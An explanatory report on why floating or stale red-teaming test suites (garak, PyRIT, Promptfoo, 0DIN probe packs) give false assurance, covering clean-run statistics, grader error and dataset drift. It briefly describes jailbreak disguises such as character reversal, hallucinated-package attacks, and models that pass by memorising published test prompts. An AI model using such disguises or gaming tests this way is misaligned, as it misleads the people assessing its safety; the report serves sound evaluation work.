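# How unpinned or stale test sets give false assurance in AI safety testing

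## What a probe pack is and how a pipeline turns it into a pass

Automated safety testing checks how an AI system responds to hostile or awkward input without a person reading every answer. A program sends the system a prepared set of prompts, another program labels each answer safe or unsafe, and a short script counts the labels. Developers run these tests on large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, and on the applications that contain them. Because a machine can repeat the test every night, vendors offer it as a step in a release pipeline, the series of automatic checks that new software must pass before it reaches users.

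The test step usually outputs a single word, "passed", which is only as reliable as the test itself. False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that the test result does not support.

The US standards institute NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In July, nine countries and the European Union followed with shared guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It mostly covers tests of what a model can do and excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. The part that labels answers is called a "detector" in one tool, a "scorer" in another and a "judge" in the international guidance. This report uses "grader" throughout.

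### One prompt, from probe to gate

Programmers build software from ready-made packages, which they fetch by name from public registries such as PyPI, the registry for the Python language. Language models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker can then register the invented name and put malicious code behind it. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Willison, 2024) summarises an experiment in which Bar Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models and looked for invented names that came up repeatedly. Lanyado registered a harmless package under one of these names, "huggingface-cli", and counted 30,000 downloads in three months.

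A test for this fault starts with a probe, which is one test input, or a small program that generates test inputs, meant to draw out a particular unsafe behaviour. The free scanner garak, which NVIDIA maintains, has a family of probes for invented packages. According to garak's reference pages, one is meant to get the model to write code that imports packages missing from the registry. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled the tool on Nmap, a network scanner that sends packets to machines and analyses the responses.

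The next part is the template, the standard wording around each task. If the task is to read temperature logs from a greenhouse sensor, for example, the template turns it into a request for Python code that does so, including the imports. Some tools also disguise the request. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* starts with a seed prompt that a model would probably refuse, such as a question about how to loot a bank, and can reverse the prompt's characters to try to get the model to answer.

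The finished prompt goes to the system under test, which returns a response. A single response is a limited sample because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. According to the international guidance, they vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool therefore collects five responses to each prompt by default.

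A grader then labels the response as safe or unsafe. The grader can be a string match, a trained classifier, a prompted language model or a person. In this example, it finds the packages that the code imports and checks each name against a stored list of real packages. If a name is missing from the list, the grader labels the response "unsafe". The label given to a single response is called the verdict.

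From the verdicts the software computes the attack success rate, the share of probes whose responses the grader labels unsafe. Where a tool sends the same prompt several times, each attempt counts separately, as in the formula in 0DIN's *Core Concepts* (0DIN is Mozilla's AI security team):

attack success rate = successful attack attempts ÷ total attempts × 100%

A run with 200 prompts and five responses to each produces 1,000 responses. If the grader labels 30 of them unsafe, the attack success rate is 3%. A run with no unsafe labels is a clean run.

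The last step is the gate, which lets a model or application proceed only if its results meet a threshold. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, a guide for users of another testing tool, includes a script that divides successes by successes plus failures and stops the build if the pass rate is below 95%. The greenhouse run, at 97%, would pass. So would a run in which most of the tests crashed, if at least 95% of the rest passed, because the tool counts errors in a separate total that the script doesn't use.

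Vendors set different thresholds. An attack success rate of 15% would fail Promptfoo's sample gate, yet 0DIN's risk scale rates anything up to 20% as "Low". This grade summarizes a whole run, and it depends on where the scale's bands are set as well as on the model's answers. Confident AI, which sells evaluation software, suggests a pass rate of 90% across a company's AI agents and says every agent must face the same configuration of attacks for the percentages to be comparable. The same condition applies when a team tests one product in March and again in June.

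### The term in use

A probe pack is a distributable set of probes, often with the graders they need. The phrase seems to be more a trade term than a standard one; 0DIN's product is one example. 0DIN's *Probes* describes the packs as drop-in extensions for open-source security tools such as garak. They add jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that 0DIN has disclosed. 0DIN draws on a bug-bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for working attacks. Each released version of a pack has its own identifier and download button, and some have release notes. 0DIN includes the downloads in its free plan and charges for direct access to the underlying prompts and responses. 0DIN's *Ship AI features your auditor can defend* describes "Curated, versioned Probe Packs" in file formats that suit garak, Microsoft's PyRIT framework or a customer's own scanner.

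A pack is different from a scanner, which sends the prompts, collects the answers and calls the graders, though the two are often distributed together. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a scanner built on garak, with 179 community probes in 35 families and six more from the bug bounty. Probe counts are a poor measure of a test's size, since one probe may send a single prompt or hundreds. In one run against an OpenAI model from 2023, Derczynski and colleagues logged 11,426 successful attacks, far more than the number of probes in garak.

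A probe pack's name does not determine how answers to its probes are graded. 0DIN's *Red-Teaming Integrations* documents a package with six probes and seven graders, and its sample commands pair those graders with any garak probe. Two teams can therefore truthfully report that they ran the same probes, yet have different tests because they used different graders.

### The parts that move

The evaluation suite is everything that determines a result, including the probe pack, templates, settings, graders, thresholds and the software that runs them. It may change from one week to the next even if the operator doesn't edit any files.

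| Component | Can it change with no edit by the operator? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Probe pack and scanner | Yes, if the pipeline asks for the newest version | A new release replaces the old one |
| Templates and disguises | Yes, on the same condition | They usually ship with the pack or scanner |
| Remote dataset | Yes | The tool downloads it under a name whose content can change |
| Hosted grader | Yes | The provider updates the service |
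| Reference scores | Yes | The publisher recalculates them |
| Dependencies | Yes, unless the operator names exact versions | The installer picks a later release |
| Settings | Partly | Defaults come with the software; values in the operator's own file stay |
| Threshold | No, if it stands in the operator's own script | |

Package versions are the most visible case. NVIDIA's standard installation command for garak upgrades any existing copy to the newest release. Promptfoo's sample pipelines call its own tool as "latest" and the red-team step as "v1", a label that maintainers can move to newer code. The most strictly pinned step in the same red-team file is fixed to one exact commit, meaning one saved state of the code. That step only installs Node.js, the general-purpose software on which the tool runs, so it has little influence on any verdict.

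Remote data is harder to notice. NVIDIA keeps garak's larger files out of the package and stores some of them on Hugging Face, a public host for models and datasets. One of these, *dart-20250811* (2025), is a list of packages for the Dart language on a branch named "main". The date in its name records when someone collected the list, but a maintainer could still upload a different file under the same name, though nothing suggests that anyone has.

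An operator who uses a hosted grader has no grader file to keep. Microsoft (2025), for example, uses an online service to judge whether its agent's attacks succeed. It warns that grading with generative models is non-deterministic, so the same answer may get a different verdict the second time, and it recommends reviewing the results before acting on them.

When a product is graded by comparison with other models, its grade depends on their reference scores. 0DIN's page for Claude Opus 4.6 showed an average attack success rate of 5.47% over 32 scans. One more scan can shift that average, and therefore how a product compares with it, even if the product's own answers stay the same.

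0DIN's package of probes and graders depends on another piece of software, garak, and requires version 0.13.3 or later. The same installation command can therefore install garak 0.18.0 on a fresh machine, along with any changes NVIDIA made between those versions.

The system under test is not part of the suite, but it can also change, since a company that hosts a model may alter how it serves the model without changing the model's name. The International Network asks evaluators to give each version of a test its own label and to record, for every run, the model version and provider, the exact commit of the test code, the prompt templates and the scoring configuration. The suite's part of that record would naturally go in a manifest, which lists every component with its version and its hash, a short string computed from the file that in practice changes if any byte of the file changes.

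### Pinned or floating, current or stale

A component is pinned if its identifier always refers to the same exact version, and floating if the pipeline names it by a reference whose content can change, such as "latest" or a branch. A floating pack leaves doubt about what the test contained.

Staleness is a separate fault. A stale pack no longer represents current attacks, models or uses, whether or not its files have changed, so an operator who knows exactly what the pack contains may still be testing the wrong things.

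The grader for invented package names has both kinds of problem. In garak's documentation, the default Python package list is dated 9 December 2021 in the introductory text but 31 October 2024 in the parameters further down the same page. An operator who copied the introduction into a test report would probably misreport which list the test used. An exact record of the file would remove this doubt about the list's identity.

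Even with such a record, the operator would not know whether the list suits the model. As the documentation explains, a list older than the model's training data causes false alarms, because real packages that appeared in between look invented. A newer list can cause false passes, because somebody may since have registered a name that the model made up. Lanyado's "huggingface-cli" was such a name. A list collected while his package was on the registry would include it, and the grader would accept it as real. The newest list is therefore not automatically the best one, and a list's date has to be judged against the system under test.

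Floating can also be deliberate. 0DIN sells a live feed of attacks alongside its fixed packs, and Thal (2026), in *The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT*, presents it as a virtue that two downloads a week apart differ. The two properties combine freely:

| | Current | Stale |
|---|---|---|
| **Pinned** | Last week's release of a pack, at an exact version, with newly disclosed jailbreaks | 666 community jailbreaks published in 2023, byte for byte the same, against a model from 2026 |
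| **Floating** | A live feed that the pipeline downloads afresh for every run | The "latest" version of a pack whose maintainers correct typing errors but add no new attacks |

Pinning a suite moves it from the lower row to the upper one without changing its column. Adding new attacks changes only the column, and it makes this month's result harder to compare with last month's.

The evidence covers four causes of false assurance. Version drift occurs when the suite changes between runs, so two results under the same name come from different tests. Ageing occurs when attacks, models or uses change but the probes stay the same. Contamination occurs when test items or close copies of them enter the data that developers use to train or tune the system under test. Wrong grades mislabel the system's response, and they can occur in any cell of the table, including the one for a pack that is both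 pinned and current.

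## The statistics of a clean run

The value of a clean run as evidence depends on how many probes the pack contains, how often an unsafe system would fail them, and whether the grader would detect those failures. Kaur (2026) works out the arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starting with the simplest case, in which the probes are independent and the scoring rule is fixed.

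### Zero failures in n probes

Suppose a system answers unsafely to a fraction p of the prompts that the pack represents. A single probe then draws a safe answer with probability 1 − p, and n independent probes all draw safe answers with probability

P(clean run) = (1 − p)^n

Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean run on 520 prompts is 0.999^520, or 59.4%. A system with that fault would pass more often than not. Kaur's figures for other sizes and rates show how quickly the picture changes:

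| True rate of unsafe answers | 250 probes | 520 probes | 2,100 probes | 10,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p yields

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 probes this is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% confidence means that a system with a true rate above 0.57% would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's rate is below 0.57% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the operator had reason to believe before the test.

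Kaur's paper is partly a defence of benchmarks. If the harm rate is 1%, 299 probes are enough to keep the probability of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed have at least that many. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, 2,995 probes are needed, more than the 2,100 in the largest suite. At 1 in 100,000, about 300,000 are needed. These harm rates are assumed, so the figures show what a suite could detect, not how safe any model is.

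For very rare faults, adding prompts soon becomes impractical, and Kaur leaves open whether adaptive methods could do better. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model steered towards harm, then reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce such answers. This needs fewer samples than plain counting, but it estimates the risk for a given query, so testers still have to choose the right queries.

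The bound also applies to single attempts. At a rate of 0.57%, an attacker who sends 520 fresh prompts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that must get through four stages to do harm and fails all ten tests at each stage. Under their model, this record supports a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts.

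Finally, a clean run bounds the rate only for prompts like those in the pack. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't measure how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, but it shows why an operator needs a reason to think the pack resembles what the system will face. Staleness weakens that reason, however many probes the pack has.

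### Whether an unsafe system would have failed

A clean run is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed. The strength of the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds before the test that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

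If an unsafe system fails 1% of probes and an acceptable one fails 0.5%, the unsafe system will have a clean run on 520 probes 0.54% of the time and the acceptable one 7.4% of the time. The ratio is about 0.07, so a clean run cuts the odds that the system is unsafe roughly fourteenfold. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the chances of a clean run are 59.4% and 77.1%. The ratio is then 0.77, so a clean run barely changes the odds.

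Kaur extends this to any method of testing. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial draws out a failure from an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The evidence in one trial without a failure, which Kaur calls the per-trial discrimination, is

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

One bit of evidence halves or doubles the odds that a system is unsafe. If each clean trial provides κ bits, a clean run of n independent trials provides nκ bits. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then provides 3.17 bits, as much as about 4,400 clean trials with prompts from a fixed list, where an unsafe system fails one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable system fails one in 2,000. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of system, κ is zero and a failed campaign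 doesn't help distinguish between them.

Contamination can also make a clean run uninformative. If developers have trained both a safe and an unsafe system to refuse a published prompt, q₁ and q₀ are both zero for that prompt, so a refusal doesn't help distinguish the two systems. Using ten thousand such prompts wouldn't change this.

Data on existing benchmarks suggest that probes differ a great deal in how well they separate models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety benchmarks to up to 192 language models. They estimated how sharply the chance of passing each item rises with a model's overall score on the trait that the benchmark measures. This statistic, which differs from κ but addresses a related problem, varied about tenfold within every benchmark. For several benchmarks, roughly ten well-chosen items were enough to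 recover the full score. Items that today's models pass may still be worth keeping, because they may catch a future model that has got worse.

To find q₁, an operator needs a positive control, a system known to have the fault. For the greenhouse test, this could be a model that regularly invents package names. If the pack passes that model too, a clean run on the product means very little. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The rate for acceptable systems, q₀, is harder to find because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

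### Probes that repeat one another

Pack authors often write many probes from one template, changing only the topic or a few words. A system that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new kind of probe. The standard adjustment is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the average number of probes per template, and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the results from one template are, from 0 if the variants behave independently to 1 if they always agree. With ten variants per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 probes give about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the formula for the bound gives only a rough approximation,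 and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the adjustment on mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between random draws. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The estimated ρ was 0.74, which makes the 100 problems worth about 13 independent ones. For a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports about 45 questions per underlying rule, a correlation near 0.90 and an effective sample of about 130. But coding tasks grouped by software project had a correlation below 0.04 in Qiu's analysis. None of these benchmarks tests safety, so their values may not apply to a probe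 pack.

The operator can't estimate ρ from a clean run either, because every verdict is the same. The value has to come from earlier runs, or from other systems that failed some of the probes.

Repeated answers to one prompt form clusters as well. The earlier run of 200 prompts with five responses each produced 1,000 verdicts, but if the five verdicts on a prompt always agree, it contains only 200 independent results. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the card lists harmful responses in four cases. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response also matters, because users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

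### Memorised probes and missed answers

Contamination and grader error can reduce the effective size of a clean run, as clustering does. The following illustration extends Kaur's arithmetic with invented values and doesn't come from the paper.

Let c be the share of probes that the system has memorised as prompts to refuse, and s the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches. The memorised probes can't reveal a fault, which leaves (1 − c)n that can. Each of these leads to an "unsafe" verdict with probability sp, where p is the system's rate of unsafe answers to similar prompts that it hasn't memorised. When p is small, a clean run is therefore worth about as much as

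(1 − c) · s · n

independent probes with a perfect grader. If n = 520, c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 520 = 52. The upper bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/52), or about 5.6%, ten times the bound for an intact pack.

| Memorised share c | Share caught s | Useful probes out of 520 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 260 | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 104 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 52 | 5.6% |

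False certification also becomes much more likely. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 0.5% chance of a clean run on the intact pack and about a 59% chance on the pack in the last row.

The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions: memorised probes always draw a refusal, the remaining probes are independent and equally likely to expose the fault, and the grader misses unsafe answers at random. If the grader instead consistently misses one type of harm, s is zero for that type, and no number of clean runs can bound how often it occurs. The operator also needs values for c and s. Comparing old public prompts with new ones can suggest a value for c, and checking the grader against human labels can supply s.

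### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

When the grader has flagged some answers, the operator can try to work back to the true rate. This takes two properties of the grader. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity, t, is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If the true rate of unsafe answers is α, the expected observed rate r combines correct catches and false alarms:

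r = sα + (1 − t)(1 − α)

Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (r + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

In the run of 1,000 responses, the grader flagged 30, an observed rate of 3%. Suppose it catches half of all unsafe answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones. The corrected rate is then (0.03 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.995 − 1), or about 5.1%. At that rate, the system gave about 51 unsafe answers. The grader caught about 25 of them, and its other 5 or so flags were false alarms. The run passed a gate that requires 95% safe answers, but the corrected share of safe answers is about 94.9%.

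The correction brings its own uncertainty, because the operator has to estimate s and t from answers that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues' approximate variance includes this:

Var(α) ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + α²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)²

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe answers in the human-labelled set. If there are 200 of each and the 1,000 responses are treated as independent, the 95% interval around 5.1% runs from about 2% to 8%, so the run can't show whether the system is above or below the gate. The interval widens as s + t approaches 1, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. When s + t equals 1, the grader flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate, so its labels can't be used to estimate α.

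The correction also fails on a clean run, because when r is zero the formula returns zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case in a food-ordering agent, whose automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If the sensitivity s is known, the operator can still divide the upper bound by s, which gives about 1.1% for 520 probes and s = 0.5. If the sensitivity could be zero, there is no useful bound to report.

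### When two attack success rates are comparable

Pipelines also use attack success rates to compare products or to check whether a new version is safer than the last. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a population of attack goals and the conditions of the attack.

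Chouldechova and colleagues' condition of conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. They examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate had 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if the highest-scoring response passed the grader, while the other method had one try. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the number of tries could explain much of the gap. They also sent 160 requests to an older model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes answers highly variable. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests.

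The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure the probability it is meant to estimate. Prompts can violate this condition. For example, one set of "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which most people would consider harmless. Graders can violate it too, even if the operator uses the same one for both systems. In a constructed example, two systems each give unsafe answers half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so the paper recommends reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system and attack method.

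Even a valid comparison needs enough data. Kaur estimates that a test with 520 prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts for each system. A test pack can therefore be large enough to show that a 1% harm rate is unlikely, but much too small to show that an update has halved the harm rate.

### Separating changes in model, pack and grader

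Suppose a product's attack success rate is 6% in March and 3% in June. If the model, the pack and the grader have all changed, the improvement could come from any of them. Two additional results are enough for a basic split. The operator runs the new model on the old pack with the old grader, and has the old grader relabel the answers stored from June. In this invented example:

| Result | Model | Pack | Grader | Attack success rate |
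|---|---|---|---|---|
| March run | Old | Old | Old | 6.0% |
| Additional run | New | Old | Old | 6.5% |
| June answers, relabelled | New | New | Old | 5.0% |
| June run | New | New | New | 3.0% |

Each row differs from the one above in a single component. Changing the model added 0.5 points, the new pack removed 1.5 and the new grader removed 2. The product looks twice as safe, but nothing in these differences suggests that the model improved. With 1,000 responses per run, the half-point rise could easily be due to chance. The two-point drop from the new grader is more reliable, because both graders labelled the same responses.

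The split depends on the order in which the components change, because the changes can interact. A new pack may be harder for the old model than for the new one, for instance, and the operator would have to run all eight combinations to see such effects. Both methods require the old pack and the old grader, which is a practical reason to pin them.

Changes to the test suite alone can move a score by several points. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% when the maintainers of a benchmark for workplace agents corrected its tasks and marking rules. The model was the same, though the eight-point rise combines the effects of the task and marking changes. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher and ranked the agents in the same order. That change would not have altered the order of a leaderboard,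 but a gate with a fixed threshold might have let through an agent it had previously stopped.

Once a provider has replaced a hosted grader, the operator can't relabel anything with the old one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled answers and having the current grader score them at regular intervals. Because the answers never change, a shift in their scores beyond normal variation suggests that the grader has changed. In 60 simulated runs with a real change of grader version, the method detected the change every time and never blamed the system under test. However, the operator has to assemble the set before the grader changes.

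For a new pack, the equivalent is to run several unchanged systems on both versions, which *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) calls "bridge evaluations". If every system's score moves by about the same amount and their ranking stays the same, maintainers can present the results as one linked series. Otherwise the March and June results belong to separate series, and the fall from 6% to 3% is not evidence of a safer product.

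## What red-teaming tools say about their own changing tests

Whether two results can be compared as part of one series depends on what changed between the runs, and an operator can find much of that in a tool's documentation and source code. The makers of garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and the 0DIN feed all describe tests that change over time. Some changes are deliberate, and others are side effects of how the software fetches its data.

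### How garak turns a run into one number

A garak run produces a separate result for every pairing of a probe with a grader. In proposing a summary score, leondz (2025), in *reporting*, argued that only someone who knew each probe well could tell from these results whether a model was good or bad. The account belongs to Leon Derczynski, first author of the garak paper. NVIDIA merged the new code in January 2026, and garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* sets out the calculation:

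1. Rate each probe–grader pair twice, from 1 (awful) to 5 (great). One rating is for the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader labelled safe. The other is for the Z-score, which compares that pass rate with the results of other models.
2. Keep the lower of the two ratings.
3. Sort the pairs into tiers by importance, and drop everything below Tier 2.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the ratings within each tier.
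5. Average the two tiers, counting Tier 1 twice.
6. Round to one decimal place.

The reference pages for garak put the probes whose failures matter most in Tier 1. Tier 2 includes probes that ask for malicious code or check whether a model repeats copyrighted text, where the main worry is a model doing worse than average. Tier 3 includes tests that matter only in particular settings, such as those for unsafe model file formats.

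The harmonic mean is the number of ratings divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low ratings pull it down hard. A 1 and a 5 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 1.7. Here is an invented run with five pairs:

| Pair | Tier | Rating for pass rate | Rating for Z-score | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
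| E | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Tier 1 = 3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 3.83

Tier 2 = 2 ÷ (1/4 + 1/3) = 3.43

Score = (2 × 3.83 + 3.43) ÷ 3 = 3.7

The score is designed to err towards pessimism. leondz kept the lower of the two ratings because any other way of combining them would conceal important failures, and rejected a percentage because 100% would suggest that the system was fully secure, which garak can never show. The documentation still tells users not to substitute the score for the full report, and calls doing so a security risk "without exceptions".

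### A score designed to move

According to garak's documentation, "No garak score is stable over time", and the developers intend this. If an operator retests a system with the same settings and a later version of garak, the score will most likely be worse. New probes may explain part of the drop. The Z-score probably explains some of the rest, because it depends on models that the operator never tested.

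The developers run garak's probes on a set of reference models, which they call a "bag". As garak's *Calibration* explains, they want models of several sizes, no more than two from any one provider, and preferably ones with downloadable weights. For each probe–grader pair they calculate the mean pass rate across the bag and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models differ. The Z-score is then

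Z = (target's pass rate − bag's mean) ÷ bag's standard deviation

A Z-score near zero is average, above +1 is much better than average, and below −1 is much worse. The developers want recent models in the bag because old ones are easy to outscore, but they acknowledge that replacing the models frequently makes runs hard to compare.

Suppose a target passes 90% of its attempts on pair B. The old bag has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and a newer bag has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05:

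Old bag: Z = (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ 0.10 = +1

Newer bag: Z = (0.90 − 0.95) ÷ 0.05 = −1

The target's responses are identical in both cases. If the lower Z-score reduces pair B's second rating from 5 to 2, the pair counts as 2 instead of 4. The Tier 1 mean drops from 3.83 to 2.90, and the score for the whole run from 3.7 to 3.1. A gate set at 3.5 would pass these responses with the old bag and stop them with the newer one.

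Both scores are correct. The newer one is lower because other models have overtaken the target. Failing to upgrade may create the greater risk of false assurance, because a team that never upgrades garak keeps its 3.7 and goes on comparing its product with outdated models. But a team that does upgrade, and expects scores to fall with each version, may blame a real regression on the new bag of models.

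Step 2 of the calculation limits how much a weak bag can inflate a target's rating. In garak's May 2025 calibration data, the reference models passed an average of only 23% of attempts on a probe that hides instructions in a translation task, with a standard deviation of 21 points. A target that passed 45% would have a Z-score of about +1.04, "much better than average", despite failing more than half of its attempts. The rating that counts would be the one for its pass rate, which would still be low.

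In the same data, a bag changed while its filename stayed the same. On 27 May the developers replaced figures dated 22 May in "calibration-2025-05.json", adding 18 probe–grader pairs and recalculating five existing ones. The mean pass rate on one well-known jailbreak rose from 37.8% to 40.5%. This fits one extra model with a perfect score, since 22 times the old mean is 8.325 and 23 times the new mean is 9.325. The file's list of models did not change, so the developers had probably filled in a missing result. The shift is tiny next to the standard deviation of 46 points and would hardly affect a Z-score. But an operator who recorded only "the May 2025 calibration" could not tell which figures the run had used, or whether the 18 additional pairs had Z-scores.

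The scoring command in garak prints a checksum, a short code for checking whether two runs are comparable. If the codes differ, the scores are "definitely not comparable", but matching codes are weaker evidence that the scores are comparable. leondz proposed a key that would identify the version and configuration, and listed what else a score depends on. According to the list, the rating boundaries are fairly stable, and the tiers, the graders and the models inside the graders change only between releases. For the external services that some graders call, leondz wrote "who knows". If a provider updates such a service overnight, the version and configuration stay the same, so the key would match even though the grader had changed.

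Old results can also change when someone reprocesses them. In a code review, NVIDIA (2025) noted that garak's tool for merging reports now recalculates Z-scores from the calibration data of the installed version. The reviewer accepted this, reasoning that users should merge reports with the version that produced them. garak's *analyze* gives similar advice for the other analysis tools and describes the summary score as "lossy and difficult to make comparable". To reproduce an old score, an operator therefore has to keep the old software as well as the old report.

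### Three ways to name a dataset in PyRIT

PyRIT, Microsoft's framework, supplies the data and lets the operator choose the tests. Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets* listed 65 datasets in May 2026. Some come with the package, and PyRIT downloads others when a program requests them. A later download may return different prompts, depending on how the loader, the code that fetches a dataset, specifies the source.

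Microsoft's PyRIT loads HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from a specific commit. In November 2025, the web address in *Source code for pyrit.datasets.harmbench_dataset* included the commit's code, "c0423b9", so later edits to HarmBench don't change what that address returns. Microsoft could choose a different commit in a future release, however, so an operator has to pin the PyRIT version to pin the data.

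Two other loaders specify only a repository on Hugging Face. Microsoft's *pyrit.datasets.fetch_jbb_behaviors_dataset* documents a function for JailbreakBench that accepts a dataset name and a storage folder but no revision. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.datasets.llm_latent_adversarial_training_harmful_dataset* also specifies only a name. Without a revision, Hugging Face's software uses the repository's default branch, so a fresh download returns whatever the maintainers have there that day.

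Microsoft's *pyrit.datasets.fetch_mlcommons_ailuminate_demo_dataset* fetches a demo dataset for AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons. The address points to the branch "main", so the file can change, like garak's list of Dart packages. This is less obvious here because the filename includes "1.0", which looks like a fixed version.

| Dataset | What the loader names | What a fresh download returns |
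|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | A commit | The same file every time |
| AILuminate demo | A file on the branch "main" | The file on that branch today |
| JailbreakBench, LLM-LAT | A Hugging Face repository | The default branch as it is today |

Because of caching, a machine that has already downloaded a dataset may not download it again. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.datasets.dataset_helper* shows that when PyRIT fetches a file from a web address, it stores the file under a name made from a hash of that address. If a file with that name already exists, PyRIT reads it without contacting the server.

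PyRIT names each stored file with a hash of its address, not its contents, and reuses that file as long as the address stays the same. This works well for HarmBench, where a new commit means a new address and so a new download. AILuminate's address stays the same when the file changes. Suppose a build server downloaded the file in March and MLCommons edited it in May. In June the server would still use the March prompts, while a colleague's new laptop would fetch the edited ones, even though both machines had the same PyRIT version, address and stored filename. Many pipelines start every run on a clean machine, and those would fetch the branch's latest version each time. The prompts in the test would thus depend on each machine's history, which few test reports record.

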